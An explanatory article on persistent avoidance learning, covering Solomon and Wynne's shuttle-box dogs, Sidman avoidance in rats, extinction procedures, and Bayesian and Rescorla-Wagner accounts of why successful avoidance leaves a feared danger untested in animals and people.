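# Persistent avoidance learning in animals as a model of untested fear

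## What is avoidance learning, and what is odd about it?

In avoidance learning, an animal or a person learns to act in ways that prevent a harmful event. The classic demonstration uses a dog in a shuttle box, which has two compartments separated by a barrier the dog can jump. The floor is a metal grid, and an experimenter can electrify either side. The dog stands in one compartment with a light on. The light goes out, and ten seconds later the dog gets a shock. It scrambles about until it gets over the barrier to the other side, where there is no current. After a pause, the light goes out on that side too, and the dog has to jump back. With practice, it jumps soon after the light goes out and avoids the shock.

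If the experimenter then disconnects the current permanently, jumping no longer helps the dog. Yet dogs in this situation have kept jumping long after their last shock.

Psychologists took up this kind of experiment in the late 1930s because they wanted a laboratory version of uncontrollable fear and anxiety, according to the review *The birth, death and resurrection of avoidance* (2017). The subject had fallen out of favour by the mid-1980s but has since come back in both psychology and psychiatry. Krypotos, Effting and colleagues (2015) point out in *Avoidance learning* that the fifth edition of the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual includes avoidance in several criteria that used to mention only fear.

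### Signals, harms and responses

The light going out is the *warning signal*, or conditioned stimulus (CS), a cue that comes before the harm and at first means little to the animal. The shock is the *harmful event*, or unconditioned stimulus (US), so called because an animal reacts to it without training. A jump after the signal but before the shock is due is an *avoidance response*.

On its first trials the dog jumps only after the shock has started, and the jump ends the shock. Psychologists call this *escape*. In avoidance, the animal acts before the harm begins and so prevents it. A recent mouse experiment, *Bidirectional Control of Orienting Behavior by the Substantia Nigra Pars Reticulata*, allows either response in each trial. A tone sounds for up to 7 seconds, and a mouse that goes through the doorway into the other compartment in that time ends the tone and the trial, avoiding the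 shock. If it stays put, up to 10 seconds of white noise and mild foot-shock follow, which it can escape by going through the same doorway.

In most of these set-ups, the avoidance response also turns off the warning signal, so a single movement both gets the animal away from the signal and prevents the harm. Wong et al. (2022), in *Avoidance of learnt fear*, distinguish these two effects. Their example of getting away from a signal is a socially anxious person who leaves a conversation (the signal) to avoid humiliation (the harm).

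The dog's jump is *active* avoidance. Avoiding harm by holding back is *passive* avoidance. In *Punishment*, the psychologist Richard Solomon (1964) described the first as learning what to do and the second as learning what not to do, and he illustrated them with two experiments in a six-foot runway. In one, the floor gives a shock five seconds after the gate of the start box goes up, and a rat learns to reach the goal box before then. In the other, a hungry rat has already learned to run to the goal box for food. The experimenter takes the food away and electrifies the alley and the goal box, and the rat soon spends its time in the start box.

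Passive avoidance can be extreme. Solomon mentioned preliminary observations of puppies that were swatted with a newspaper for eating horsemeat and rewarded for eating pellets. When only horsemeat was available, they would starve rather than eat it.

Experiments with a light or a tone are *signalled* avoidance. In *unsignalled* avoidance, which Murray Sidman introduced in 1953, the experimenter gives no cue. Shocks arrive at fixed intervals, every 5 seconds in a common version, and each response postpones the next shock, by 30 seconds for instance. A rat that keeps responding can put the shock off indefinitely. (Some theorists reply that there is a signal after all, a silent one: the passage of time, or the feel of the animal's own body since it last moved.)

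### Two kinds of learning in one box

In Pavlovian learning, an animal learns that one event predicts another. Pavlov's dogs heard a metronome before they got food, and began to salivate at the sound. The food arrived whether they salivated or not. In instrumental learning, an animal learns that its own action changes the outcome. For example, a rat learns that pressing a lever brings a food pellet.

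Avoidance learning looked like Pavlovian conditioning at first. The Russian physiologist Vladimir Bekhterev found that a dog would lift its leg at a signal that had come before shocks, and he took the movement for a conditioned reflex. Krypotos and colleagues give two reasons why the comparison with Pavlov's dogs fits poorly. First, dogs naturally salivate at food, whereas the avoidance response is a voluntary movement that the experimenter usually chooses. Second, lifting the leg cancelled the shock, whereas salivating did not affect whether the food came.

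The present view is that avoidance combines Pavlovian and instrumental learning. *Behaviorist approaches to investigating memory and learning*, a primer, describes signalled training as Pavlovian at first, because the shock follows the signal on the first few trials until the animal happens to respond. In *Reducing shock imminence eliminates poor avoidance in rats*, Laughlin, Moloney and colleagues (2020) built this stage into their design by starting training with one shock that no response could prevent. After that, white noise warned the rats of a half-second foot-shock on each of 15 trials a session for ten days. If a rat crossed to the other side of the chamber during the noise, the noise stopped, a five-second tone played and no shock came.

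To check whether the rats had learned that crossing worked or were only moving about, Laughlin and colleagues added a yoked control group to one experiment. Crossing had no effect on the shocks these rats received. By the end of training they crossed fewer than 0.2 times per warning signal on average, far less often than the rats whose crossings did affect the shocks. This is good evidence for the instrumental part. Krypotos and colleagues tested the Pavlovian part in human volunteers, who saw one geometrical shape that always came before a shock and another that never did. The experimenters then removed the electrodes. In a symbolic reaction-time task, where no response could affect the shapes or shocks, the volunteers were still quicker to avoid the first shape and approach the second than to do the reverse.

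The two kinds of learning can also interfere with each other. A frightened rat freezes, and a freezing rat can't cross to the other side. With standard methods, about a quarter of rats freeze a lot and avoid poorly, which had discouraged researchers from using the procedure. Laughlin and colleagues overcame this by lengthening the warning signal from the usual 15 seconds to 240. Every rat in that group avoided every shock from the third session to the tenth.

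### Extinction

Psychologists use the word "extinction" for both a procedure and its possible result. In the *extinction procedure*, the experimenter turns the harmful event off and keeps presenting the signal. The result, if it comes, is that the fear or the response fades. The distinction rarely matters in ordinary Pavlovian learning, where the animal's fear gradually declines as the signal keeps coming without the shock. But in avoidance learning, the experimenter can run the procedure for a long time and see no fading.

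Dymond (2019), in *Overcoming Avoidance in Anxiety Disorders*, adds that researchers studying humans have used "extinction" for different procedures. Some turn off the shock but let people keep avoiding, while others also block the avoidance response. The two procedures probably have different effects.

Extinguishing avoidance differs from extinguishing lever-pressing for food, which partly explains the dog's odd position. When an experimenter stops rewarding lever-presses with food, the rat finds this out by pressing the lever. When an experimenter turns off the shock for a dog that avoids perfectly, the dog still jumps and gets no shock, just as before. Only the consequence of not jumping has changed. To change what follows a jump, the experimenter would have to keep giving shocks that the dog can't prevent. Dymond counts this too as a way of extinguishing avoidance, one that comes from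 the instrumental tradition. The animal eventually stops trying to avoid the shock but still fears the signal.

### The puzzle

The first puzzle is what rewards the jump. The common-sense answer is that jumping prevents the shock, but then the reward is an event that didn't happen, and the behaviourists who dominated psychology at the time held that a non-event could not cause anything. Even without that assumption, the answer is incomplete, because a dog asleep in its kennel isn't getting a shock either, and this doesn't reward sleeping. The lack of a shock seems to count only if the animal had some reason to expect one. Two-factor theory, an early solution, held that the reward is relief from the fear that the signal causes. Psychologists in the instrumental tradition have answered instead that a consequence can strengthen an action without following it at once, and that in unsignalled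 avoidance a fall in the overall number of shocks is enough to keep an animal responding.

The persistence is just as hard to explain if one starts from the signal. A signal should stop causing fear once shock no longer follows it, and a dog that always jumps in time sees the light go out on every trial without getting a shock. Dymond quotes the neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux and his colleagues: "every trial is an extinction trial once avoidance is fully acquired". Taken literally, this means the fear should start to fade once the dog jumps reliably, even with the current still connected. The dog would then wait too long, get a shock and learn to jump again. With the current off, there would be no shock to re-teach it, and the jumping should die out. Yet avoidance often persists, in people as well as in animals.

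Both difficulties concern a jump that is not followed by a shock. Instrumental learning should strengthen the jump because it succeeded, but Pavlovian learning should weaken the fear that motivates it because the signal came without a shock.

What the dog can observe on each trial depends on whether it jumps in time and whether the experimenter has the shock switched on.

| | Shock on | Shock off |
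|---|---|---|
| **Dog jumps in time** | No shock | No shock |
| **Dog stays** | Shock | No shock |

The two entries in the top row are identical, so a dog that jumps on every trial has the same experience whether the current is on or off and can never tell which. The entries in the bottom row differ, so a dog that stays finds out whether the current is on, even if it stays only because it was slow to jump on one trial.

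The long-signal rats of Laughlin and colleagues are a real example of the top row. From the third session to the tenth, each rat had 120 trials with the shock equipment switched on, and none received a shock. Those trials would have gone the same way if somebody had disconnected it after the second session. Once the rats had learned the response, they usually crossed within 15 seconds, with well over three minutes of the warning signal left.

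How much an animal can learn from staying put depends on how reliably shock followed when it stayed before. If shock had followed every failure to jump, a single stay without one is strong evidence that something has changed. In another of their experiments, Laughlin and colleagues shocked some rats on only 25 per cent of the trials on which they failed to cross. A rat in that group learns little from one stay without a shock, because that would happen three times in four with the shock still on. Ten such stays in a row would be much stronger evidence, since the chance of that with the shock still on is about one in eighteen.

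Passive avoidance reverses this pattern. The rat in Solomon's start box learns nothing about the alley by staying where it is, and would have to run to find out. Likewise, the puppies learn nothing about the horsemeat by leaving it alone. Whether avoidance is active or passive, it keeps the animal from finding out if the danger remains.

This concerns only what the dog has a chance to learn. The missing information may not be why it keeps jumping. The dog might be jumping out of habit, for example, with little fear left.

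The same table applies to many human problems. Dymond uses the example of hand-washing, which is sensible before a meal but can become a compulsion in obsessive-compulsive disorder. Someone who washes for an hour and doesn't fall ill would also have stayed well if their hands had been clean to begin with, so the washing, in Dymond's phrase, "prevents disconfirming experiences". A person with a social phobia who turns down every gathering is in the same position as the rat in the start box. Clinicians usually hold that this sort of avoidance keeps anxiety disorders going, as Hofmann and Hay (2018) note in *Rethinking Avoidance*, and a core part of the standard treatment is to have patients face the threat for long periods while the therapist discourages them from avoiding it. Much avoidance is sensible, such as staying out of a building that an earthquake may have weakened. The difficulty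 can arise even without shocks or fear, for any learner whose actions determine what it observes, including a computer program that chooses between options and sees only the result of the one it picked.

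## How long does avoidance outlast the danger?

The dog in the shuttle box comes from experiments Richard Solomon ran with Lyman Wynne in the early 1950s. In *Traumatic Avoidance Learning: Acquisition in Normal Dogs* (1953), they trained 30 mongrel dogs, giving each ten trials a day. The light went out and a gate above the barrier rose ten seconds before the shock was due. Solomon and Wynne set the current just below the level that locks a dog's muscles, because a dog in that state can't jump.

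A dog counted as trained once it had gone ten successive trials without a shock. After that, no shock could occur, however slowly the dog responded.

The dogs learned quickly, typically receiving a handful of shocks before first jumping in time and few after that. Their successful jumps came rather late in the ten seconds at first, then sooner. The dogs kept getting faster even after they had met the criterion and received their last shock.

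The faster a dog jumps, the longer it can go on jumping after the shock is turned off. A dog that usually takes eight or nine seconds will sometimes take eleven and find out that the current is off, but one that usually jumps within two or three seconds will hardly ever find out. Suppose, to use invented rates, that a dog has ten trials a day and is too slow on one trial in 20. It should find out after about two days on average. If it's too slow on only one trial in 500, finding out should take about 50 days. The criterion of ten trials in a row without a shock doesn't separate these two dogs very well, because the slower one would meet it on any given ten trials about 60 per cent of the time.

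### Trying to make the dogs stop

Solomon and Wynne then worked with Leon Kamin on ways to stop trained dogs from jumping, and they reported the results in *Traumatic Avoidance Learning: The Outcomes of Several Extinction Procedures with Dogs* (1953).

The simplest procedure for stopping the jumping was to leave the shock off and keep giving the signal. But the dogs kept jumping, and their jumps tended to get faster over the shock-free trials.

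Krypotos and colleagues treat this result as one of the strongest criticisms of the theory that fear drives avoidance, because on that theory the jumping should have died out along with the fear. (They describe the signal as a buzzer, but the dogs' signal was the light and the gate.) The result is a problem for the theory only if the dogs' fear had faded. The dogs were free to jump throughout these trials, and the experimenters inferred the dogs' fear mostly from the jumping itself, so the persistent jumping can't show whether the fear had faded.

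In another procedure, the experimenters blocked the jump on some of each day's trials by putting a sheet of glass between the two compartments. The dog then had to stay with the signal and could find that no shock came. Most dogs kept jumping on trials without the glass.

The experimenters also tried punishing the jump by electrifying the compartment the dog was jumping into. Staying put was now safe and jumping was painful, the reverse of what the dog had learned in training. Most dogs kept jumping into the shock, and many jumped faster than before. Combining the glass with the punishment did stop most of the dogs.

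| Procedure | What follows a jump | What follows staying | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Current off** | No shock | No shock | Dogs kept jumping, often faster |
| **Glass on some trials** | No shock | No shock, and the dog has to stay on those trials | Most dogs kept jumping |
| **Punished jumping** | Shock | No shock | Most dogs kept jumping, many of them faster |
| **Glass and punishment** | Shock | No shock, and the dog has to stay on some trials | Most dogs stopped |

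The table suggests why neither method did much alone. A dog behind glass learns that staying is harmless, but it has no reason to stop jumping, which takes little effort. It may also learn only that the signal is harmless when the glass is in. A punished dog has a reason to stop, but it can't discover that staying is safe unless it stays. It experiences the old signal followed by a shock, much as in early training, and this could easily renew its fear. The combination gave the dogs both pieces of information. This is only an interpretation, since the experimenters could observe what the dogs did but not what they had concluded.

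The punished dogs also show that failing to discover a change can't be the only obstacle to ending avoidance. When the current was off, a jumping dog had the same experience as in training. When the experimenters punished jumping, every jump gave the dog clear evidence that conditions had changed, yet most dogs kept jumping.

### "Partial irreversibility"

In 1954, in *Traumatic Avoidance Learning: The Principles of Anxiety Conservation and Partial Irreversibility*, Solomon and Wynne proposed two principles to explain this persistence. The first, anxiety conservation, held that a quick jump preserves the fear by cutting it off before it fully develops. The second was partial irreversibility. They argued that when a signal comes before very intense pain, the animal's tendency to react to that signal with anxiety increases permanently, and that extinction can weaken the reaction but can't return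 it to its level before training.

This claim goes well beyond what the experiments could show. If a dog is still jumping when an experiment ends, its avoidance has lasted at least that long, but calling it permanent would require other evidence. All 30 dogs also received a severe shock. If intense pain is what makes fear irreversible, dogs trained with a mild shock should recover completely, but the 1953 training experiment had no such group for comparison.

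The claim has some support, though. A fear that seems to have gone can come back after a delay or in a different place, as one would expect if some residue survives extinction. But extinguished responses also return after ordinary Pavlovian training with mild events, or even with food, so a lasting residue may be a normal feature of extinction that doesn't depend on trauma.

A replication with dogs is unlikely. Solomon and Wynne chose shocks almost strong enough to stop a dog from moving, and the dogs yelped, trembled and soiled the box during early training. An ethics committee today would ask whether milder shocks or another method could answer the question, and most current work uses rats with much weaker shocks, or human volunteers who can leave. This is clearly better for the animals, but it means that the most famous evidence on persistence comes from a level of shock that few researchers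 will test again.

### Avoidance that fades within hours

In *Extinction of Sidman Avoidance Behavior*, Shnidman (1968) trained three rats to press a bar using Sidman's procedure, in which each press postpones the next shock. Unlike the dogs, the rats quickly stopped once she turned the shocks off, in less than one four-hour session.

Shnidman trained and extinguished each rat on three schedules, in a different order for each rat:

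- On one schedule, a press postponed the shock by 20 seconds. If the rat didn't press, shocks came every 5 seconds.
- Another schedule was the same, except that a press bought the rat 40 seconds.
- On the third, white noise came on 15 seconds after the last press, and the shock followed 5 seconds later.

The third schedule also sets 20 seconds between a press and the next shock, so it differs from the first only in the noise. The noise made the rats slower to stop pressing. Changing the postponement from 20 to 40 seconds made only a small difference.

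The gap between the two experiments is smaller in responses than in time. The dogs had weeks of daily sessions, while extinction took Shnidman's rats less than four hours. A rat that presses once every 20 seconds, at the last possible moment, would press 720 times in four hours, and a dog given ten trials a day would need 72 days to make as many jumps. The rats may have stopped after far fewer presses, however, because four hours is only an upper limit.

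The schedule also makes it unusually easy for a rat to find out that the danger has gone. If a rat on the 20-second schedule stops pressing for a minute while the shocks are on, it gets nine of them, the first at 20 seconds and another every 5 seconds after that. If the shocks are off, it gets none. One such pause is therefore very strong evidence that the shocks have stopped, and a rat that has to time its own presses is likely to pause now and then. A dog that misses one jump goes through only one wait without a shock, and may not miss another jump for weeks.

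Three rats are a small sample. Each one also went through extinction three times, and animals often extinguish faster when they have done it before. Giving each rat the schedules in a different order reduces this problem but can't remove it with so few animals. I trust the broad finding, that unsignalled avoidance can disappear within hours, more than the exact ranking of the schedules.

### Rodents in between

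Most laboratory rodents fall somewhere between these extremes. Moutoussis, Shahar and colleagues (2018), in *Computation in Psychotherapy, or How Computational Psychiatry Can Aid Learning-Based Psychological Therapies*, discuss rodent data in which avoidance wanes after the shocks stop, but only over hundreds of trials (at ten trials a day, 300 trials take a month). They argue that avoidance can slow the loss of a belief in danger but can't strengthen the belief. If they are right, avoidance should decline slowly after the last shock, and the dogs may have been early in that decline.

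The dogs jumped faster over time, which a slowly fading belief in the danger shouldn't cause. But practice alone could have sped them up, whatever they believed about the current.

How long avoidance lasts also depends on the animal's strain. Wistar-Kyoto (WKY) rats, an inbred strain that researchers use as a model of an inhibited, anxious temperament, learn to avoid nearly every shock. According to the review *Inhibited Personality Temperaments Translated Through Enhanced Avoidance and Associative Learning Increase Vulnerability*, they keep responding after the shock is turned off, partly because they were already avoiding almost all shocks and so have little chance to notice the change.

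The review also describes a pattern that this can't explain. WKY rats responded less by the end of an extinction session, so they had apparently learned something, but they still made an avoidance response on the first trial of the next session. Housing the rats in pairs to make them less anxious sped up the decline within a session but didn't eliminate that first response.

This may also apply to the dogs. If avoidance weakens during a session and partly recovers overnight, ten trials a day would favour persistence, because each session ends before avoidance weakens much. Shnidman's rats, by contrast, had hours of uninterrupted practice without shock. Solomon and Wynne didn't compare short sessions with long ones, so this remains a guess.

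Researchers also differ in what they call persistent. Several recent experiments use a task in which a rat presses a bar for food and can step onto a platform to avoid a shock when a tone sounds. *Persistent active avoidance correlates with activity in prelimbic cortex and ventral striatum* examines why some rats still avoided after two days of tones without shock. One possibility was that they hadn't had time to learn that the tone was now harmless, so the experimenters took the platform away and repeated the sessions daily until the tone no longer interrupted a rat's bar-pressing much. Only 45 per cent of the rats reached this point by the third session, while 23 per cent needed a fourth and 32 per cent needed a fifth.

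A rat that still steps onto the platform after two days may be no more stubborn than a typical rat. This is a much weaker kind of persistence than the dogs showed, although the same word is used for both.

In similar platform experiments, rats lost their fear of the tone at a fairly ordinary rate even when they had a history of avoiding. *A history of avoidance does not impact extinction learning in male rats* compared rats that could avoid the shock with yoked rats that couldn't. Both groups showed less and less fear of the tone over two to four days without shock, both in the two experiments that left the platform in place and in the one that removed it. The experiments measured fear, such as freezing, so they don't show how soon the rats would have stopped avoiding. They do show that an available escape route doesn't always preserve an animal's fear for long.

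### What makes avoidance last

Shnidman's comparison is the most direct evidence that a warning signal prolongs avoidance. Shnidman found that the rats didn't press to avoid the noise itself, so the effect can't be explained by their disliking it. A simpler explanation is that the animal can use the signal to know when to act. A rat without a signal has to keep time for itself, so it will sometimes press late and find out that the shocks have stopped.

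"Partial reinforcement" can mean two different things in avoidance experiments, and they should have opposite effects. In one version, an animal that fails to respond is shocked only some of the time. Laughlin and colleagues, for example, shocked rats on a quarter of the trials on which they failed to respond. The animal then learns little from waiting unharmed, so avoidance should last longer. In the other version, responding prevents the shock only some of the time. When the experimenter turns the current off, the animal can notice that the shocks have stopped even if it always responds, so avoidance should fade faster.

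A human experiment by Xia and colleagues, which Dymond describes, fits the second prediction. Avoidance that had worked only some of the time faded more readily than avoidance that had always worked, and responses that had never prevented a shock faded fastest. In animal experiments from 1968 and 1971, partial reinforcement instead made avoidance last longer, though it was combined with other features, such as a delay before the response ended the signal. The disagreement may come from differences in procedure, but it means that "partial reinforcement prolongs avoidance" isn't a safe general rule.

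**The shock itself.** It seems natural that a stronger shock should leave a more lasting fear, and Solomon and Wynne built partial irreversibility on that idea. The dogs can't confirm it, for want of a comparison group. But more experience of shock does seem to matter. In Bagne, in *Avoidance Conditioning*,

 

a thesis on hooded rats, some animals got further shocks between training and extinction, and could escape from them. These rats then took longer to stop avoiding. Whether the rats could escape the shock during the original training made no difference, although Bagne warned that the way the rats got from the shock area to the safe area might have blurred that comparison.

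**The burden of responding.** Jumping a barrier ten times a day takes a dog little effort, and the dog has nothing better to do in the box. A rat that has to press a bar several times a minute for hours works harder, and a rat on a platform gives up food because it can't press the food bar from there. Avoidance that demands more should break down more easily, since the animal has a reason to skip a response and skipping one reveals that the danger has gone. The experiments described here don't isolate this factor, however. Shnidman's schedules differed from the dogs' task in so many ways that we can't attribute the difference in persistence to this factor alone. Dymond also lists several human experiments on "low-cost avoidance" in which the shock was off.

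*Prolonged avoidance training exacerbates OCD-like behaviors in a rodent model* compared rats that had 8 days of platform training with rats that had 20. Both groups then had four days of tones without shock, while a barrier kept them off the platform. The two groups froze about equally at first, but the rats with 20 days of training were still freezing more on the fourth day, and their avoidance was more persistent afterwards. These rats also pressed the bar less in the intervals before the tones, which the experimenters interpreted as a sign of more general anxiety.

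Long training can't explain the dogs' persistence, because they met their criterion quickly. But each jump with the current off gave them more practice, so a dog that began extinction with little practice would soon have had a lot.

### Were the dogs typical?

The dogs had nearly everything that might be expected to make avoidance last. They got a clear signal on every trial, and in training every failure to jump in time brought a severe shock. Jumping took little effort. They had only ten trials a day, and they soon jumped fast enough that accidental delays must have been rare. Their behaviour is therefore not good evidence of how avoidance normally proceeds in animals.

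Solomon and Wynne's dogs were mongrels, so their persistent avoidance doesn't depend on the temperament of one inbred strain, as it might with WKY rats. Rodents given much weaker shocks also keep avoiding well after the danger has gone, so near-paralysing pain isn't necessary. But avoidance in rodents usually declines, over anything from a few hours to hundreds of trials, and the dogs are best seen as the slow end of that range.

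Outside the laboratory, how long avoidance lasts probably depends more on the number of occasions than on the amount of time. A socially anxious person who gets one invitation a month and turns each one down has 12 trials a year. If their avoidance needed 300 trials to fade, as it may in some rodents, that would take 25 years. People can learn in ways that rats can't, such as by talking to somebody who went to the party. But a fear can last for decades without being unusually resistant to extinction, because the situation comes up so rarely.

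## Why does successful avoidance leave the fear untested?

In 1973 the psychologists Martin Seligman and James Johnston proposed that a trained animal expects a shock if it stays in the box and no shock if it jumps. It prefers no shock, so it jumps, and no shock comes, as it expected. The animal gains more evidence that jumping is safe but learns nothing about what would have happened if it had stayed. Its expectation about staying is an *untested fear*, an expectation of danger that the learner's own behavior gives it no evidence about.

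Krypotos and colleagues explain that the theory also has an emotional part, in which the animal learns to fear the signal through ordinary Pavlovian conditioning. But the jump depends on the expectations and the preference, so the animal could keep jumping after the fear faded. Similarly, most people who lock their front door at night feel no fear of burglars while they do it. Seligman and Johnston could therefore explain why Solomon and Wynne's dogs kept jumping without knowing whether the dogs were still afraid.

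Krypotos and colleagues also point out that the theory treats all avoidance responses as alike, although rats learn to avoid a shock by running much sooner than they learn to avoid it by moving their tails. They add that it leaves open how expectation and fear are related, so it can't explain why fear comes back when an experimenter blocks the response. Peter Lovibond's later expectancy model fills this gap by making fear depend on how strongly the animal or person expects harm. Someone who can avoid the shock doesn't expect it and is fairly calm. If the response becomes unavailable, they expect the shock again and the fear returns. Lovibond assumes that these expectations are explicit knowledge that a person could put into words, which is more plausible for people than for rats.

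### A worked example

The expectancy account can be put into numbers with Bayes' rule, which gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change a belief. Suppose a dog is choosing between two hypotheses. If the danger is still there, staying brings a shock 90 per cent of the time. If the danger has gone, staying never does. Jumping always prevents the shock in either case. The dog starts out 99 per cent sure that the danger is still there, which is odds of 99 to 1. (These numbers are invented, but they are reasonable for an animal that got a shock nearly every time it was slow.)

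The dog updates the odds by multiplying them by a ratio, which is the probability of what it has just observed if the danger is still there, divided by the probability of the same observation if the danger has gone. When the dog jumps and gets no shock, both probabilities are 1, so the ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 99 to 1, even after a thousand such jumps.

Suppose somebody forces the dog to stay, and no shock comes. That outcome had a 10 per cent chance if the danger was still there and was certain if it had gone, so the odds that the danger is still there fall to a tenth of what they were. The last column of the table gives the number of shocks the dog should expect if it stays once more, which is 0.9 times its belief that the danger is still there.

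| Stays without a shock | Odds of danger | Belief in danger | Expected cost of staying again |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 99 to 1 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| **1** | 9.9 to 1 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| **2** | 0.99 to 1 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| **3** | 0.099 to 1 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| **4** | 0.0099 to 1 | 0.01 | 0.009 |
| **5** | 0.00099 to 1 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |

Three stays are enough to make the dog think the danger has probably gone, but it should keep jumping because a jump is much less bad than a shock. If a jump is a thousandth as bad, jumping is worthwhile whenever the figure in the last column is above 0.001. It is therefore still worthwhile after four stays, when the dog is 99 per cent sure it's safe, and stops being worth the effort only after the fifth. If a jump were a tenth as bad as a shock, the dog could stop jumping after three stays.

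Continued jumping doesn't show that an animal strongly believes in the danger, let alone that it's very frightened. If jumping takes little effort and the shock would be severe, believing there is a one-in-a-hundred chance of shock is enough to keep the animal jumping.

If staying had brought a shock a quarter of the time, as it did for some of Laughlin and colleagues' rats, each stay without a shock would cut the odds by only a quarter. Starting from the same 99 per cent, and with the same easy response, the animal would need 36 such stays before it should stop avoiding.

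Should the dog stay on purpose to find out? If the danger is real, finding out costs about one shock, and the dog is 99 per cent sure that it's real. If the danger has gone, finding out saves a thousandth of a shock on every later trial, and the dog gives that a 1 per cent chance. The dog would have to expect about 99,000 more trials to break even, which is 27 years at ten trials a day. Given its beliefs, then, the dog is right not to test them. (A Bayesian agent that plans ahead can get stuck in the same way if its starting beliefs are lopsided enough.)

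A thousand jumps leave the dog's belief unchanged only if jumping always prevents the shock. Suppose that in training one jump in a hundred had failed. Each jump without a shock would then be slight evidence that the danger had gone, multiplying the odds of danger by 0.99. A thousand of them would lower the dog's belief that the danger remained from 0.99 to about 0.004. This is probably why partly effective avoidance faded more readily in Xia and colleagues' experiment. It also means that the more reliable a precaution is, the less evidence its success provides about whether it is still needed.

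### The response as a safety signal

It may seem far-fetched that a dog compares hypotheses. Associative learning theory reaches a similar conclusion while assuming much less, using a rule that Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972:

ΔV = αβ(λ − ΣV)

V is the associative strength of a cue, or how strongly it predicts the harmful event, and ΔV is the change in V on one trial. λ (lambda) is the amount of learning the event can support, which we can set at 1 for a shock and 0 for no shock. ΣV is the total strength of all the cues present, so it represents how much shock the animal expects. The *prediction error*, λ − ΣV, is the difference between what happened and what the animal expected. α and β set the speed of learning and depend on how noticeable the cue and the event are.

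If a warning signal has a strength of 1 and the dog stays but no shock comes, the prediction error is 0 − 1 = −1, and the signal loses strength. With a learning rate of 0.2, its strength falls to 0.8 after one such trial, 0.64 after two and 0.51 after three.

When the dog jumps, it feels itself jumping and sees the other side of the box. These sensations are also cues, and they have always occurred when an expected shock didn't come, so they have a negative strength. A cue like this is a *conditioned inhibitor*, or safety signal. If its strength is −1, the total is 1 − 1 = 0. The dog expects no shock and gets none, so there is no prediction error and the warning signal keeps its full strength. Treanor and Barry's *Treatment of Avoidance Behavior as an Adjunct to Exposure Therapy* makes the same point about therapy, that equally strong threat and safety cues cancel each other out and the patient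 learns nothing.

Evidence from animals suggests that safety signals can preserve fear. In a 1983 experiment by Soltysik and colleagues, cited in *From safety to frustration* (Cassaday, Muir and colleagues, 2023), a conditioned inhibitor protected a conditioned fear response from extinction.

However, the protection may be only partial. On the dog's first successful jump, the sensations of jumping have no strength yet, so the dog expects a shock and is surprised when none comes. The rule spreads this surprise over all the cues present, so the jump becomes a safety signal, but the warning signal also loses some strength. If both change at the same rate and the dog never gets another shock, they stop when the signal is at 0.5 and the jump at −0.5. The signal keeps its full strength only if the dog is occasionally too slow while the current is on and gets a shock. In the Bayesian example, by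 contrast, jumping protects all of the belief.

The rule also has the known fault of treating safety as a negative amount of shock. If a safety signal with a strength of −0.5 appears alone and no shock follows, the prediction error is 0 − (−0.5) = +0.5, so the signal should gradually lose its strength. Treanor and Barry report that numerous animal studies have failed to find this loss.

One possible explanation comes from a human experiment by Melchers, Wolff and Lachnit (2006), in which volunteers judged how certain foods would affect a fictional person's hormone levels. For one group, the levels could rise or stay the same. For the other, they could also fall. Presenting the inhibitory food by itself weakened its effect only in the second group. An animal can't receive less than no shock, so it has no reason to be surprised when nothing follows a safety signal. This favours the simpler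 idea that the animal correctly expects no shock after jumping.

The response might also work less directly, as a *negative occasion setter*, a cue that switches off the link between the signal and the shock. Krypotos and colleagues describe an experiment by De Houwer and colleagues in which two stimuli always came before a shock, and volunteers learned to cancel the shock by pressing a different key for each stimulus. In the test, volunteers expected a shock more when they could not press a key than when they could. This held even for a key that the experimenters had sometimes followed with a shock, which should have stopped it from working as a plain safety signal. The volunteers' expectations also carried over between the two keys, as occasion setting predicts, but later work by Declercq and De Houwer suggested another explanation for this.

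If the occasion-setting account is right, the belief a therapist needs to change is closer to "this situation would have been dangerous if I hadn't done that" than to the more general "this situation is dangerous".

### Protection from extinction in people

In *Safety behaviours preserve threat beliefs*, Lovibond, Mitchell and colleagues (2009) tested how avoidance affects the extinction of fear. They paired neutral stimuli with electric shocks and taught volunteers to press a button that prevented the shock. They then presented one of the feared stimuli without the shock. The experimental group could press the button during this extinction phase, but the control group could not. At the end, both groups saw the stimulus with no button available.

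Volunteers rated how strongly they expected a shock, and the experimenters measured their skin conductance, which rises with sweating and is commonly used to gauge arousal. The control group showed normal extinction on both measures. The experimental group still showed high ratings and strong skin conductance responses, as though the extinction procedure had taught them little. Lovibond and colleagues called this *protection from extinction*, and compared pressing the button to the things anxious patients do to keep themselves safe during exposure therapy.

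In the worked example's terms, the control group had a series of forced stays and the experimental group had a series of jumps. Both the Bayesian calculation and the Rescorla-Wagner rule predict the result.

But the groups also differed in how closely the test matched the extinction phase. It looked the same for the control group, but the experimental group no longer had the button, and extinction often fails to carry over when the situation changes. *Protection from extinction in human fear conditioning* (2000) lists this among several factors that may add to the effect. So some of the experimental group's fear may have come from the change itself, rather than from believing that the button had kept them safe.

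In *Low-Cost Avoidance Behaviors are Resistant to Fear Extinction in Humans*, Vervliet and Indekeu (2015) tracked people's ratings from trial to trial. In their first experiment, 20 participants saw a picture of an office with a desk lamp. Blue light meant that a shock was coming, and yellow light meant that it wasn't. After two trials with each colour, a red button appeared that would cancel the shock. Participants rated the blue light as less and less dangerous over the eight trials with the button. When the experimenters removed the button, the ratings jumped back to about where they had been before it appeared. The low ratings applied only to the blue light with the button available, and participants had never stopped believing that the blue light was dangerous without it. They had no reason to, because a shock would still have followed the blue light if they hadn't pressed the button.

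Most of these experiments give people a button to press or not, but Wong and Pittig (2021), in *A dimensional measure of safety behavior*, used a slider. Setting it to 70 per cent cut the chance of a shock to 30 per cent. Half of the participants could also earn up to 4 cents a trial, but earned less the more they avoided. After showing each shape 12 times with the shock turned off, the experimenters removed the slider.

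The analysis of the first experiment included 98 people. In the group without the reward, the gap in shock expectancy between the dangerous shape and the harmless one widened by about 45 points on a 100-point scale when the slider was removed. The gap at the test was also wider for people who had avoided more on the last extinction trial, with an estimated difference of 23 points between no avoidance and full avoidance. The change of situation alone can't easily explain this, since everybody lost the slider. However, participants chose their own settings, and those more convinced of the danger may have chosen higher ones.

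The money led people to avoid less, and their expectation of shock then fell more during extinction. But at the test, their protection from extinction wasn't significantly smaller than the other group's. Wong and Pittig suggest that the reward may have been too small for some people. Rewards for not avoiding might also explain why the rats in the platform experiments lost their fear of the tone at an ordinary rate, since they had to give up food to avoid.

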